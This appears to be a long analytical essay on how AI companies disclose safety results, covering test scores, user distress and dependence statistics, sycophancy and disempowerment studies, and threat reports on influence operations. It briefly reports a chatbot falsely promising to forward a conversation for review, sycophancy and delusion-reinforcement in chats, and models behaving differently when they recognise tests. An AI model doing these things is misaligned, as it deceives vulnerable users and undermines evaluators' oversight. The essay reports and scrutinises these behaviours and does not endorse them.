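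The experts also read transcripts, and their comments describe behavior that the percentages don't show. They found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user intended, and sometimes loosened a limit it had already set. It was also somewhat more likely than Mythos 5 to comply when a request came with an innocent-sounding purpose. For example, it was slightly more likely to speak as a violent extremist when the request was framed as an academic or historical exercise. A company building a chatbot for schools could test its product with requests framed this way.

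Still, an AI playing a suicidal person may not write like one. Anthropic's second test, described in a post on protecting users' wellbeing, uses real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm that users shared anonymously through a feedback button. Claude has to continue each conversation from the middle. The earlier replies came from older Claude models, which sometimes handled the subject badly, but the new model processes them as its own. It tends to stay consistent with them, which makes changing direction harder, "a bit like steering a ship that's already moving". The test measures whether a model can recover from a bad start, and Anthropic cautions that it does not measure how likely failures are in ordinary use.

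The GPT-6 Astra system card includes OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, which also draw on real use. They are sets of hard cases, and OpenAI scores a model by its safe completion rate, the share of answers it judges to be safe. A model can succeed either by refusing a request or by answering only the harmless part.

The argument for choosing hard examples is that a test can't show which model is better if every model scores 99 percent. Mowshowitz makes this point about another OpenAI test in the review of the GPT-5.5 card. An earlier model had scored 99.8 percent on that test, which Mowshowitz considers far too high for a realistic test.

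OpenAI's shorter public summary leaves out the scores. OpenAI says there that Astra responds more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests, some from real use and some from testers trying to provoke bad answers, and that it is better at avoiding needless refusals. OpenAI says the improvement extends to serious cases in which the danger lies in the context rather than the request itself. For instance, a question about doses of a medicine is ordinary from a nurse but worrying from someone who has just described feeling hopeless. This problem is important and subtle, but a reader has to go to the full card to find out how large the improvement was.

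OpenAI publishes some unflattering results. In the card for GPT-Live, the score on emotional reliance, an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot for comfort or company, fell from 0.88 to 0.82. That means failures rose by half, from 12 in every 100 test cases to 18. When scores are high, a small drop generally means a large proportional rise in failures, so it helps to compare failure rates (1 minus the score) instead.

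### Child safety

"Child safety" includes both stopping adults from using a model to abuse or exploit children and protecting children who use the model.

xAI's refusal test deals with the first subject and begins its list of serious crimes with creating or distributing child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's six tests for under-18s deal with the second. OpenAI reports that Astra applies age-appropriate limits more consistently for these users than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Anthropic has less reason to run tests of that kind on claude.ai, which it restricts to adults. Businesses that serve minors with its models must adopt additional safeguards. A parent comparing chatbots therefore can't put the companies' child safety results side by side, even before worrying about differences in method.

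Anthropic's child safety results for Fable 5.1 show how much the length of a conversation can matter. The model responded harmlessly to 99.90 percent of single harmful messages on the API, but behaved appropriately throughout only 84 percent of long conversations. Someone who read only the first figure would think the problem was almost solved. The two tests use different material and marking, so the gap isn't purely an effect of length, but the simulated users in the long test get many chances to draw the model into harmful behavior, as a determined offender would.

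Anthropic's test is too small to show whether the new model, which scored 84 percent, is worse than Mythos 5, which scored 89 percent. The scores have margins of error of 5 and 6 points, which makes the margin on the 5-point difference nearly 8 points. The decline is clear, however, on the general test of harmful requests.

The perfect score on claude.ai doesn't prove that failures never happen, and Anthropic reports no margin of error for it. If the test had 100 conversations, for example, a true failure rate of 3 percent would still produce a perfect score about one time in 20. A 3 percent failure rate would be serious for conversations of this kind.

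### Bias and elections

Anthropic measures two kinds of bias. One test checks whether the model treats political positions even-handedly, and the summary of the Opus 5.5 card reports that it does so slightly better than Opus 5. The other is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a public test for stereotypes. It presents short scenes about people from different social groups and asks, for instance, which of them did something wrong. Some scenes don't contain the answer, and the model should then reply that it can't tell. If it keeps picking the same group instead, it is probably relying on a stereotype.

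Outsiders made that test, so any developer can run it, and readers have some chance of comparing models from different companies. But a model that answers short puzzles well could still rank job applicants unfairly. An employer who wants to use Claude to screen applications would learn more from a test with application letters that differ only in the applicant's name.

Elections have received more attention lately. With Opus 5, Anthropic introduced a test of long conversations about elections and reported fewer failed and borderline answers than from Opus 4.8. It later reported that Opus 5.5 scored slightly lower than Opus 5, but within the margin of error. A reader learns the direction of each change and that the Opus 5.5 change may be noise.

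Unlike these test scores, the figures in Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) come from an analysis of 250,000 real conversations from a single week. About 0.51 percent of US conversations on claude.ai were specifically about elections or voting. In about 0.01 percent, people asked Claude whom or what to vote for. Requests that broke Anthropic's rules on election integrity appeared in about 0.002 percent.

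This is much closer to the information a reader wants about prevalence, but the smallest figure is imprecise. If Anthropic calculated it from the whole sample, 0.002 percent is about five conversations, and chance alone could easily have made that two or ten. Five in 250,000 sounds negligible, but the same five make up roughly 1 in 250 of the conversations about elections.

The figure also counts what users asked for, not what Claude answered. A user who asks about the voter registration deadline and gets the wrong date could miss the chance to vote, even though no one broke a rule. A reader concerned about that harm would need a separate measure of accuracy.

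Anthropic's tests for covert influence campaigns cover deliberate attempts to mislead voters and others. The newest version has 16 scenarios, each used to generate 10 conversations. The scenarios include inventing networks of fictitious citizens to post online and profiling dissidents. Many of the requests look like ordinary work, such as fixing code or editing text, and the simulated user reveals the deception gradually. In one type of case, Mythos 5.1 helped with legitimate messages for a social media campaign but refused to write the coordinated posting schedule and fake account histories that would have made the accounts look like independent people. Under the new rules, even partial help toward a harmful result counts as a failure.

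### A change without a starting level

A more basic difficulty with Google's cards is that they report safety results as changes from an earlier model. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card compares the model with Gemini 3.0 Pro, using automated tests rather than human graders or testers trying to break the model. It reports a change of +0.10 percent for text safety, labelled "non-egregious". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) likewise reports a change of -10.4 percent.

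Google describes the differences in the newer card as absolute, which means percentage points. If the earlier figure is also in percentage points and counts answers that break the rules, a minus sign is an improvement. The table shows some of the situations that would fit the earlier figure under those assumptions.

| Rule-breaking answers before | After a fall of 10.4 points | Share of the problem removed |
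|---|---|---|
| 10.4% | 0% | All of it |
| 20% | 9.6% | About half |
| 50% | 39.6% | About a fifth |
| 90% | 79.6% | About a ninth |

In the first row, the new model never breaks the rules in Google's test. In the last, it still breaks them four times out of five. Both results would appear in the card as -10.4 percent. A reader can infer that the older model failed at least 10.4 percent of the time, since a rate can't fall below zero, but can't work out the new model's rate.

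The next card doesn't give the actual rate either. If +0.10 means slightly more rule-breaking, as "non-egregious" suggests, it could be a doubling from 0.1 to 0.2 percent or a trivial rise from 39.6 to 39.7 percent. Adding up the changes over many cards would still give only the total change. If Google published one actual rate and kept the test the same, readers could use the reported changes to calculate the rates for earlier and later models.

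Even a complete set of rates would come from offline tests, so it wouldn't show how often users get harmful answers. Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores have the same limitation, but they are absolute rates, so a reader can see, for example, that Fable 5.1 on the API fails more than one time in 20 on a known kind of request.

The overall scores also don't show who is at risk. The text safety score combines different kinds of harm, so a model could get better at refusing to write hate speech and worse at responding to suicidal users without any change in the total. In *Gemini 3*, Mowshowitz complained that Google gave little information about how its safety testing went and no reports from third parties.

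Google seems to want its cards to be short. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, which lists them, calls them "simple, structured overviews". Keeping them short has some value, since few people will read a 200-page card, but a starting rate would add only one column to the table.

Google now also publishes a much longer document, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). It has about 90 pages on weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of human control and the company's safeguards before its assessment of the model's alignment. The contents list shows threat models, assessments against capability levels and outside testing for those subjects, far more than the earlier model cards offered on everyday harms. None of the headings in those pages mentions self-harm, child safety or bias. The nearest is a chapter of about 15 pages on harmful manipulation, which could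 bear on elections. The extra detail in those pages is about severe risks, so it doesn't fill the gap in the Gemini 3 cards.

As of November 23, Google's list had a model card for Gemini 4 Argon but none for the newer Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon.

### What xAI and Meta leave out

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) limits its scope to severe, large-scale harm from malicious use or loss of control, so it mostly leaves out harm to people who have no bad intentions. A refusal test can't detect when a lonely user becomes dependent on a chatbot or a biased model marks down a job applicant, because neither case involves a request for help with a crime. xAI does list self-harm among the requests its model should refuse, but a good response to someone in danger requires more than refusing.

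xAI's conclusions are also hard to pin down. It judged that Grok 4 Fast "presents a low risk for malicious use and loss of control", and that its safeguards could "curtail a majority of the risk". A majority could be 51 percent or 99.

xAI used some tests that outsiders designed. AgentHarm measures how often a model with access to software tools completes malicious tasks, with and without tricks to get around its safeguards. AgentDojo measures how often an attacker can hijack a model for another purpose, such as stealing private data. Readers can compare companies' results more easily on tests like these than on private ones. Both Grok cards are more than a year old, so they aren't a reliable guide to what xAI tests now.

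Studies by Wan and colleagues and by Reuel and colleagues found that Meta's newer cards lack the list of harmful behaviors and the detailed bias tests that the company once published. A developer choosing Llama 4 would have had to run such tests itself, and users of its product would probably never have learned whether it did.

### Comparing cards, and the missing pass mark

Anthropic published the Fable 5.1 card on September 1, the Opus 5.5 card on September 22, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on November 9. Readers usually can't draw a trend from the scores in successive cards, because the tests change as well as the models.

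Anthropic warns that its scores for older models differ from those in earlier cards because of routine updates to the tests. It sensibly prints new scores for the older models beside those of the new one. A reader who wants to know whether Fable 5.1 is safer than Fable 5 should therefore compare the two rows in the September card, not a June figure with a September one. Comparisons between subjects are unreliable even within a card. Each kind of long conversation has its own marking scheme, so a higher score for child safety than for violent extremism wouldn't mean that the model handles child safety better.

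Anthropic's new test for influence campaigns shows why companies keep changing their tests. It covers subtler kinds of manipulation than the old test and marks partial help more harshly, so Anthropic learned more than it would have by keeping the old one. But readers can't directly compare the new scores with earlier ones. A company could reduce this problem by running both versions once on the same model and publishing the two scores.

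Comparisons between companies are even weaker, because each company uses its own rules, prompts and graders. OpenAI's 0.82 for emotional reliance and Anthropic's 84 percent for child safety share a scale but measure different harms by different methods. Public tests avoid some of these problems, but once their questions are on the internet, they may end up in a model's training data.

A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. In its discussion of Astra's alignment, OpenAI acknowledges that this limits what its evaluations can show about the model's general behavior. If models also recognize tests about suicide or fraud, those scores could be too high, and rerunning the same prompts wouldn't reveal the error.

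The scores for ordinary harms are also reported without a limit that would have stopped the release. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 after finding that, on the API, it gave harmful help more often than the four other models compared. That may have been reasonable, given the strict grading and the much better results on claude.ai. But without a stated limit, readers can't tell whether the company would have accepted a score of 90 percent, or 80.

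One election-related test does have a limit. In it, Anthropic has a version of the model with no safety training against harmful requests run a simulated influence campaign. Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation, but the company called the result inconclusive because the test has become too easy for current models and its targets are simulated people. Both objections are fair, but at least the second applied before the model took the test. A limit would be more convincing if the company said beforehand what it would do when a model crossed it.

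## What have companies revealed about distress and dependence among their users?

OpenAI has estimated how many people show signs of distress while using ChatGPT. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on October 27, 2025, gives figures for psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot.

### What OpenAI counted

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
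|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing possible signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| The same in people, at 800 million weekly users | 560,000 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired answers from GPT-4o to the October GPT-5, judged by clinicians | 39% (n = 677) | 52% (n = 630) | 42% (n = 507) |
| Answers that met OpenAI's guidelines, August and October GPT-5, judged by software | 27%, then 92% | 77%, then 91% | 50%, then 97% |
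| Estimated fall since August in real answers that missed the guidelines | 65% | 65% | about 80% |

The company gave only percentages, which Platformer converted into numbers of users based on OpenAI's figure of more than 800 million weekly users. Some users showed signs of more than one type of distress or dependence, so the total number of users showing signs could be anywhere from 1.2 million to almost 3 million.

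The user figure for suicide covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Dividing one by the other therefore doesn't show how much of a suicidal user's chat is about suicide.

The clinicians found a 39 percent drop in undesired answers, while automated grading found that failures on mental health fell by 89 percent, from 73 in 100 to 8. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model. That should, if anything, have made the improvement look larger, because OpenAI had already reported that the first GPT-5 gave fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. The gap probably arose partly because the automated test used cases that earlier models had got wrong, so almost any change would have helped. The clinicians may also have objected to answers that OpenAI's guidelines allow.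 Their figure seems the safer guide to progress, and it means that about 61 of every 100 undesired answers remained.

Even the clinicians often disagreed with each other. Pairs of them gave the same verdict, desirable or undesirable, 71 to 77 percent of the time. Two people approving answers at random would agree 50 percent of the time if each approved half of them, and 68 percent of the time if each approved 80 percent. So the clinicians' agreement may be moderate or only a little better than chance, depending on how many answers they approved.

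OpenAI published examples of the answers it wants, so readers can dispute its standard. In one, a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people. ChatGPT's reply encourages human company, then asks what makes talking to ChatGPT feel better. Platformer objected that this invites the user to compliment ChatGPT, which is an odd way to discourage dependence.

### Why rare signs are hard to count

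OpenAI warned that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the results significantly. It compared the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

For example, suppose a million people use a chatbot in a week and 500 of them, or 0.05 percent, are planning suicide. A detector catches 90 percent of those 500 (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else (its false-alarm rate).

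| Invented example | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning suicide | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Not planning suicide | about 1,000 | about 998,500 | 999,500 |
| Everyone | about 1,450 | about 998,550 | 1,000,000 |

The detector classifies 99.9 percent of users correctly, but 69 percent of the people it flags aren't planning suicide. A company that reported the flagged share as the prevalence would put it at 0.145 percent, nearly three times the true rate.

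Anyone who knows both error rates can correct for this. If *p* is the true share, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

flagged share = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*), so *p* = (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

The next table applies the formula to OpenAI's figure of 0.15 percent for suicidal planning, treating it as the raw share that was flagged. The error rates are invented.

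| Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | True share | People, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10% | 0.06% | about 440,000 |
| 90% | 0.01% | 0.16% | about 1.2 million |
| 50% | 0.01% | 0.28% | about 2.2 million |

OpenAI published neither error rate and didn't say whether it had corrected its estimates, so the 1.2 million figure could be well above or below the real number.

Because of false alarms, a company's figures could also understate real progress. If the number of people planning suicide in the first example fell by half, to 250, the detector would still flag about 1,225 users, only 16 percent fewer than before.

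### Signs of distress and actual harm

OpenAI measured signs in conversations and whether answers followed its own guidelines. It didn't measure whether anyone got better or worse after using ChatGPT.

Many of these users would have been in distress anyway. Platformer cites an estimate that about one in eight young adults in the US seriously considered suicide during 2024. That yearly figure for one age group can't be compared directly with a weekly figure for users of all ages around the world, but it suggests that any service with 800 million users will have many who are suicidal. To learn whether ChatGPT makes users' distress worse, researchers would have to follow them over time and compare them with similar people who don't use it.

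The mixture of real-use figures and test scores confused some of the press. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reported that OpenAI admitted its tools fail to direct people to help such as crisis lines 9 percent of the time. The 9 percent is the share of answers that failed the test on which OpenAI reported a 91 percent score. The test used deliberately hard conversations, and an answer could fail for reasons other than a missing helpline.

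OpenAI was fairly specific about its response. Besides retraining the model, it expanded access to crisis hotlines, moved sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. It gave no figures on what happens after its systems flag a particular person, and two outside accounts suggest that this omission is important. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Steven Adler (2025), who used to work on safety at OpenAI, analyzed more than a million words of conversation in which ChatGPT persuaded a user, Allan Brooks, that the world's fate depended on him. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. When Brooks tried to report the problem, ChatGPT falsely promised to pass the conversation to OpenAI for review. The Pulitzer Center's investigation *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes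 a tiny group of reviewers who can't keep up with the disturbing messages. Neither account shows how common such failures are, which OpenAI could show by publishing how many flagged conversations its staff read and how quickly.

### Whether the problem is growing or shrinking

Platformer welcomed the October figures and hoped for an update within six months or a year that would show whether the changes had worked.

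Two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) provided some new evidence. OpenAI had run A/B tests, in which some users get a new version of a product while others keep the old one, and compared how often each model gave undesired responses in sensitive conversations. It published the direction of each change and how confident it was in that change, but no rates. The table shows these results beside the offline scores, where higher is better, and compares each model with its GPT-5 predecessor.

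| Subject and model | Offline score, old and new | Early result in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health, Instant | 0.944, then 0.883 | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Mental health, Thinking | 0.466, then 0.684 | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Emotional reliance, Instant | 0.986, then 0.945 | Worse, low confidence |
| Emotional reliance, Thinking | 0.812, then 0.785 | Better, high confidence |
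| Suicidal intent, Instant | 0.893, then 0.909 | No change, low confidence* |
| Suicidal intent, Thinking | 0.959, then 0.958 | Better, low confidence* |

*The real-use result covers self-harm and suicide as a whole.

OpenAI had high confidence in only one of the real-use results, and that result conflicts with the offline score. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the offline emotional reliance test but better with real users, an improvement the offline scores alone would not have shown. Both results may be correct, because the offline test consists mostly of very long conversations that already contain bad answers from older models. A model can improve in ordinary chats and still get worse at recovering from the most difficult ones.

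Most of the other results are too uncertain to show much, because bad answers are rare and the A/B tests were small. OpenAI said it would keep measuring after launch to get more precise results.

The offline test also seems to have changed in those two weeks. The August model scored 0.507 for emotional reliance in OpenAI's October addendum and 0.688 in the November card. Comparing the old model's score from the addendum with the new model's score from the card would greatly overstate the improvement.

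The A/B tests count bad answers, so they don't update the October estimates of how many users are in distress. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, has no new prevalence figures either, but it says ChatGPT had passed 900 million weekly users. If the October percentages still held, that growth alone would have raised the number showing signs of suicidal planning from 1.2 million to 1.35 million. Even a new estimate might not show whether the percentages had changed, because OpenAI has cautioned that later measurements may not be directly comparable with its first ones.

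The February update gives more detail about OpenAI's response. In October, Johannes Heidecke, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, had told Platformer that the company was exploring easier ways to reach an emergency contact or a hotline. In February, OpenAI said it would soon let adults name a trusted person for ChatGPT to notify when they may need support. It also said it was developing tests that simulate long conversations about mental health.

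### Figures about teenagers

OpenAI published its first figures on teenagers' use of ChatGPT in October 2026, two months after it began introducing a version for under-18s. Teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and fewer than 2 percent use it for more than three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026).

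The average is reassuring about typical teenagers but is little help in judging the ones most likely to become dependent. The 2 percent is more useful, though readers need the number of teenage users to work out how many people that is. OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* gives a total of 1.2 billion users of all ages. If 50 million of them were teenagers, a purely illustrative number, 2 percent would be a million.

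OpenAI also reported that nearly half of teenagers paused or ended the chat within five minutes of a reminder to take a break, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news story based on Reuters reporting. OpenAI took this as evidence that its measures are working, but some of those teenagers would have stopped anyway. An A/B test with a group that got no reminders could show how many.

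On the same day, the nonprofit Common Sense Media published a test of the alerts meant to tell parents when a teenager discusses suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Using more than ten test accounts, it found that alerts often came late or not at all, and that ChatGPT didn't consistently suggest a crisis line or professional help. OpenAI replied that linking a parent's account to a teenager's can take hours to take effect, so most of the tests may have finished before the alerts were working. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations had produced any alerts.

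So few accounts are enough to show that failures happen, but not how often. OpenAI has the information to settle the argument. Common Sense Media had earlier asked how many families had linked their accounts, how long alerts take to arrive, and how often the system fails to send an alert when it should. Those three numbers would be more useful than the average time spent chatting to parents deciding how far to rely on the alerts.

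### What Anthropic found in conversations with Claude

Anthropic has used a tool called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio, to study its users' conversations. An AI model reads and sorts the conversations, and the researchers see only totals and summaries, which protects users' privacy but makes mistakes hard to spot.

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) started with 4,459,238 conversations, according to its appendix. After excluding creative writing and similar tasks, it found 131,484 conversations (2.9 percent) in which people came for advice, coaching, counseling, company or romantic roleplay. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5 percent. Gizmodo reported a similar share from OpenAI's usage research, in which about 2 percent of ChatGPT messages came from people using it as a therapist or friend, though that figure counts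 messages rather than conversations.

These low figures don't rule out dependence. Anthropic didn't count by user, so the 0.5 percent could come from many people who tried a companion chat once or from a few who have one every night. Anthropic acknowledged that this limitation made emotional dependence hard to study.

Anthropic also compared the tone of each user's first three messages with that of the last three. People usually ended slightly more positive, which Anthropic took as a sign that Claude generally doesn't reinforce negative patterns. It noted that people may simply describe a problem first and then discuss it more neutrally. A better mood can also be a bad sign, because someone with a delusion may feel relieved when a chatbot confirms it. Anthropic left delusions out of that study and examined them in the next one.

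**Disempowerment.** *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. The paper calls a conversation disempowering if it leads a person toward false beliefs, value judgments that aren't really their own, or actions that go against their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for these effects. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the potential in the rest from "none" to "severe". The stronger model then looked for evidence that the effect had happened, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written.

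| Finding | Frequency |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Severe potential to distort value judgments | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Severe potential to distort actions | about 1 in 6,000 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048%, or 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had taken an action at odds with their values | 0.018%, or 1 in 5,600 |
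| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | about 1 in 300 |

The second and third rates come from a summary of the study, *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*.

The 0.076 percent is close to OpenAI's 0.07 percent for psychosis and mania only by coincidence. OpenAI counted users who showed signs of illness in a week, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which Claude did something like confirm a delusion or invent information, whether or not the user was ill.

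Their study comes closer to measuring harm than OpenAI's disclosure does. In some conversations, Claude endorsed a user's belief in a conspiracy, and the user then ended a relationship or sent confrontational messages because of it. Other users sent a partner or relative messages written by Claude and regretted it, with comments like "it wasn't me". The researchers think their counts of such cases are probably too low, since most people who regret taking a chatbot's advice won't go back and tell it.

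But false alarms could inflate the counts, as they could with OpenAI's. When the researchers compared the classifier with human raters, more than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of the human's on a four-level scale. It could still rate a moderate case severe, which matters a lot when severe cases are one in a thousand. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise. They published their prompts so that other companies could run the same analysis, something OpenAI's October post didn't offer.

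The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. A company that reports one average for all its users will hide this difference, because about 40 percent of Claude.ai conversations are about programming.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations in which Claude showed potential to distort their beliefs, judgments or actions, and to those in which they had apparently come to believe something false. Approval fell below average only when there were signs, often including regret, that users had judged or acted against their own values. Satisfaction scores are therefore poor evidence that a user is being well served, and the improving tone in Anthropic's earlier study may be too.

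Sharma and colleagues also looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. More conversations about risky subjects can't fully explain the rise, because the rate also went up within those subjects. The researchers couldn't tell whether newer models had contributed, whether people had become more open with Claude, or whether different people were sending ratings. This is still more informative than OpenAI's single estimate, but the trend may not hold for users who don't rate their conversations.

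**Flattery in personal advice.** Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) has the clearest link between a measurement and a response. In roughly 38,000 of a sample of about 639,000 users' conversations from March and April, users asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed or praised too readily, in 9 percent of these. The rate was 38 percent for spirituality and 25 percent for relationships, where Claude might declare a partner in the wrong after hearing one side. Relationships came up much more often than spirituality and accounted for about 1,100 of the roughly 3,400 sycophantic conversations.

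Anthropic then looked at what triggered the sycophancy and found that Claude was sycophantic in 18 percent of conversations where the user pushed back and 9 percent of the others. It wrote training examples based on those situations, and its next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. That comparison used conversations that earlier models had handled badly, so it doesn't show that the 25 percent rate in ordinary use also halved. Anthropic also says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data.

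### Who else can see the evidence

In spring 2026, Anthropic (2026) let three outside groups design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. Its contracts allowed it to review their work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and material that could help people break its rules, but not to block unwelcome findings. One group, at the University of Oxford, is studying how people feel while using Claude. Its early results link warmth from Claude with users being more positive, but don't show which causes which. The researchers never saw the conversations, so they too had to rely on Claude to sort them. Anthropic believes this was the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data.

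Google and Meta met none of the 2025 transparency index's indicators on usage data. xAI's refusal tests from that year don't show how many users ask for help with self-harm.

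## What do threat reports and enforcement figures disclose about misuse?

People who use chatbots to defraud or deceive others try to hide what they're doing, so AI companies employ investigators to find them. The companies publish what they learn as threat reports, which describe a few cases in detail, and enforcement figures, such as the number of accounts they have banned.

### How a threat report is made

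Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) came out in September and covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Automated safeguards flag some accounts for investigation, and investigators find others while looking into a region or a type of operation. Anthropic found signs of one network of about 70 fake news sites when they published almost identical articles on the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

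Investigators then try to establish who is using an account and where the output goes. The people behind three Iranian propaganda operations disguised their location but repeatedly told Claude which institutions they worked for. Anthropic found public sources that supported this. It also matched text that Claude had written for Russian state media to published items, including a Telegram post with about 2,000 views.

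The company bans the accounts, adjusts its detection systems and shares "indicators", such as web domains and account names, that other companies can search for. Sharing matters because threat activity is seldom limited to one platform, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes. Each company therefore sees only part of an operation. For example, Anthropic found a man in Bangladesh using Claude to write fake news and descriptions of pictures to go with it, but could only guess that he made the pictures with another company's model.

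Last, the company chooses which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. That suits security staff who want to learn about new methods, but it probably leaves out a lot of routine fraud, which may hurt more people. A company's own interests could also affect the choice. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June, covers two Chinese campaigns about American technology policy, one of which blamed AI data centers for higher electricity bills. These may well have been worth exposing, but OpenAI has a commercial stake in that debate, and a reader would want to know how the campaigns compared in size with others OpenAI had found.

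### A case from each company

Anthropic's September report covers seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, surveillance and fraud. OpenAI now tends to publish shorter reports more often. Its latest, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 8, covers one Russian and one Iranian influence operation. Google Threat Intelligence Group published the newest edition of its series *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) on November 16.

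Google Threat Intelligence Group's reports draw on activity on Gemini, the group's own research, and Mandiant, a Google business that investigates security breaches for the organizations affected. Google can therefore start an investigation from a victim, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI usually start from a user account. Google's reports also cover misuse of other companies' AI, so their cases can't be read as a record of harm done with Gemini.

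The table applies the three-part test to one case from each company. Google's is from its September edition.

| Case | Harm named | Measured? | Response stated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: a commercial platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia | Deception of voters, and false allegations against an opposition politician and civil society groups | About 1,000 fake accounts; low rating for spread | Account removed, indicators published |
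| OpenAI: a Russian front "think tank" in Latin America | False stories about Ukraine, and local staff who didn't know whom they worked for | High rating for spread | Accounts banned, information sent to authorities |
| Google: theft of login details by a criminal using AI agents | Theft from an organization's cloud systems and beyond | Under six hours from start to finish | Accounts and other assets disabled in several of the report's cases |

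All three describe the harm well. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Russian operators recruited people in Latin America who did research for the fake institute in good faith. The operators also claimed to have sent Peruvian schools a forged official email telling them to hold events about Ukraine that referred to a controversial nationalist. *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press.

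The measurements are weaker. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* leads with the six hours in Google's case. That figure helps a security team plan how fast it must react, but it doesn't measure how many people lost money or had to replace their passwords.

Anthropic and OpenAI both rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far an operation spreads. Category Two operations appear on several platforms without reaching real communities, while Category Three operations show some signs of reaching them. Anthropic put the Malaysian platform in Category Two. OpenAI put the Russian operation in Category Five, its first rating that high.

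A shared scale is useful because the companies' safety tests have so little in common, but the ratings involve a good deal of judgment. Anthropic placed the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, even though it found no evidence that they reached a wider audience. Under the definition it used for Malaysia, that seems closer to Category Two, so I wouldn't give much weight to a one-step difference.

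The scale also measures spread, and DiResta (2026) points out in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that it remains unclear whether such campaigns change public opinion. Some harm doesn't depend on audience size. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), from August, describes another false institute, which filled its website with copied academic work. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's supposed experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere. One, on migration, appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian food scientist. OpenAI judged the immediate impact "limited" because few people saw the posts. That is fair about public opinion, but it leaves out the academics whose names the institute used.

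Anthropic and OpenAI are careful about figures they can't confirm. The Malaysian platform's dashboards recorded millions of views for one official's account, but Anthropic warns that these numbers come from the operators' own tools. OpenAI found that the Russian operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

### What the cases leave out

Anthropic's account of the Malaysian case describes the platform in detail, including its coverage of all 222 parliamentary constituencies, but omits how many similar platforms the company found that year. OpenAI's August report refers to "a cluster" of banned accounts without giving the number. A government deciding how much to spend on countering foreign propaganda needs those totals more than another vivid example.

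Nobody can directly count the operations a company missed, but the company could report how many of its cases began with an outside tip, since its own systems hadn't yet caught those.

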